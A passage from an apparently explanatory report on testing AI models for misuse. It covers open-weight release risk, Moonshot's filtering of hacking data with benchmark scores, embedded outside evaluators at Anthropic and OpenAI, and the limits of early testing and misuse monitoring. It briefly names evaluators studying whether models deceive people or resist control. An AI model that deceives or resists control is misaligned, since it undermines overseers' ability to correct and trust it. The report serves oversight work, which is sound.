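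That comparison is too harsh if another open model would soon have offered the same ability. If a rival were due in four months, the earlier release would account for about $20 million of the harm. Developers who are slightly ahead of their competitors can make this argument seriously, but each of them can also use it to excuse the next release, and the total harm keeps growing.

Testers also need to try harder when a model's weights will be public. Barnett and Thiergart say a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Testers of a closed model may have versions without safety training that attackers can't get. Once weights are public, attackers can remove the safety training themselves and have years to improve their methods.

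### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to allow for this when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not raise the level of hacking ability available to everyone. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws:

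| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, but this would hardly slow down an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the average number of attempts per success would rise only from 1.10 to 1.23, while the chance of ten successes in a row would fall from 37% to 12%. Such filtering therefore does the most harm to users who need consistent results, including lawful security firms.

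The rest of K3.1 Pro's additional training raised the score far more than the cuts lowered it. Anyone who wanted the few points lost to the cuts could also download DeepSeek's model instead. Even so, Moonshot was right to measure the danger before publishing the weights, and to offer the model through its own service first, from 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. It could still have changed its plans during those 12 days, although that is very little time to discover how people misuse a model.

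### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company tested early enough. Until recently, they often received only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

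Anthropic began giving outside evaluators from METR employee-like access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six team members received desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

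The access led to a report within three weeks, but readers cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them.

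OpenAI announced a more limited program on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, following models through training, testing and internal use. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of behavior such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

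OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

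These assessments are limited in what they reveal about misuse, more by their subject than by the evaluators' access. Apollo and Transluce are studying whether models deceive people or resist control, and METR's published assessment is about AI research. Evaluators who watch a model throughout its training could notice a new hacking ability months before release, but only if someone asks them to look for one.

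### Why early tests may not be the best warning

Some early tests are cheap enough to repeat every month. The 59 hacking attempts in the earlier example would cost about $3,000. But the biology trial with 153 novices scheduled almost 24,000 hours of laboratory work, and newer models came out before its results were ready. No company can run a trial like that at every stage of training, so a developer has to rely on written tests between trials and save the laboratory work for a model that does unusually well on them.

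Early results can also be wrong. A partly trained model may fail a test because it does not yet follow instructions well, and people may be wrongly reassured by its low score. Frequent deadlines make careless testing more likely. During the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their methods. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The company also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.

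Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can give dependable advance warning. Tests can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the weaker form that developers hope to see first, or both may appear between two rounds of tests. In AISI's Zero Energy results, one model always failed and a successor months later almost always succeeded, so this worry is realistic. More frequent tests would reveal such a jump sooner but could not predict it.

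Access controls can limit misuse regardless of a model's capabilities. If a company releases a model only to customers whose identity it has verified, most criminals will have to wait for an open copy, so a bad test result is less alarming. But this protection lasts only as long as the open-weight lag, perhaps two to six months, and doesn't apply to a model whose first release is open.

For some kinds of misuse, monitoring how people use a model gives better warning than testing what it can do. It was clear without testing that Grok could edit photographs, but requests to undress women in them were growing before they surged, and someone counting those requests each day could have raised the alarm. Monitoring also shows which abilities misusers want, so a company can avoid restricting those that nobody abuses. It works best when each early misuse does limited harm and goes through a company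 that can see it.

A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't go through any such company. Investigators can still look for signs of misuse in fraud complaints or attacked networks, but by then there are victims. With biological weapons, the first successful misuse could be the catastrophe, so developers have to test for dangerous capabilities beforehand, even though the tests are expensive and hard to interpret.
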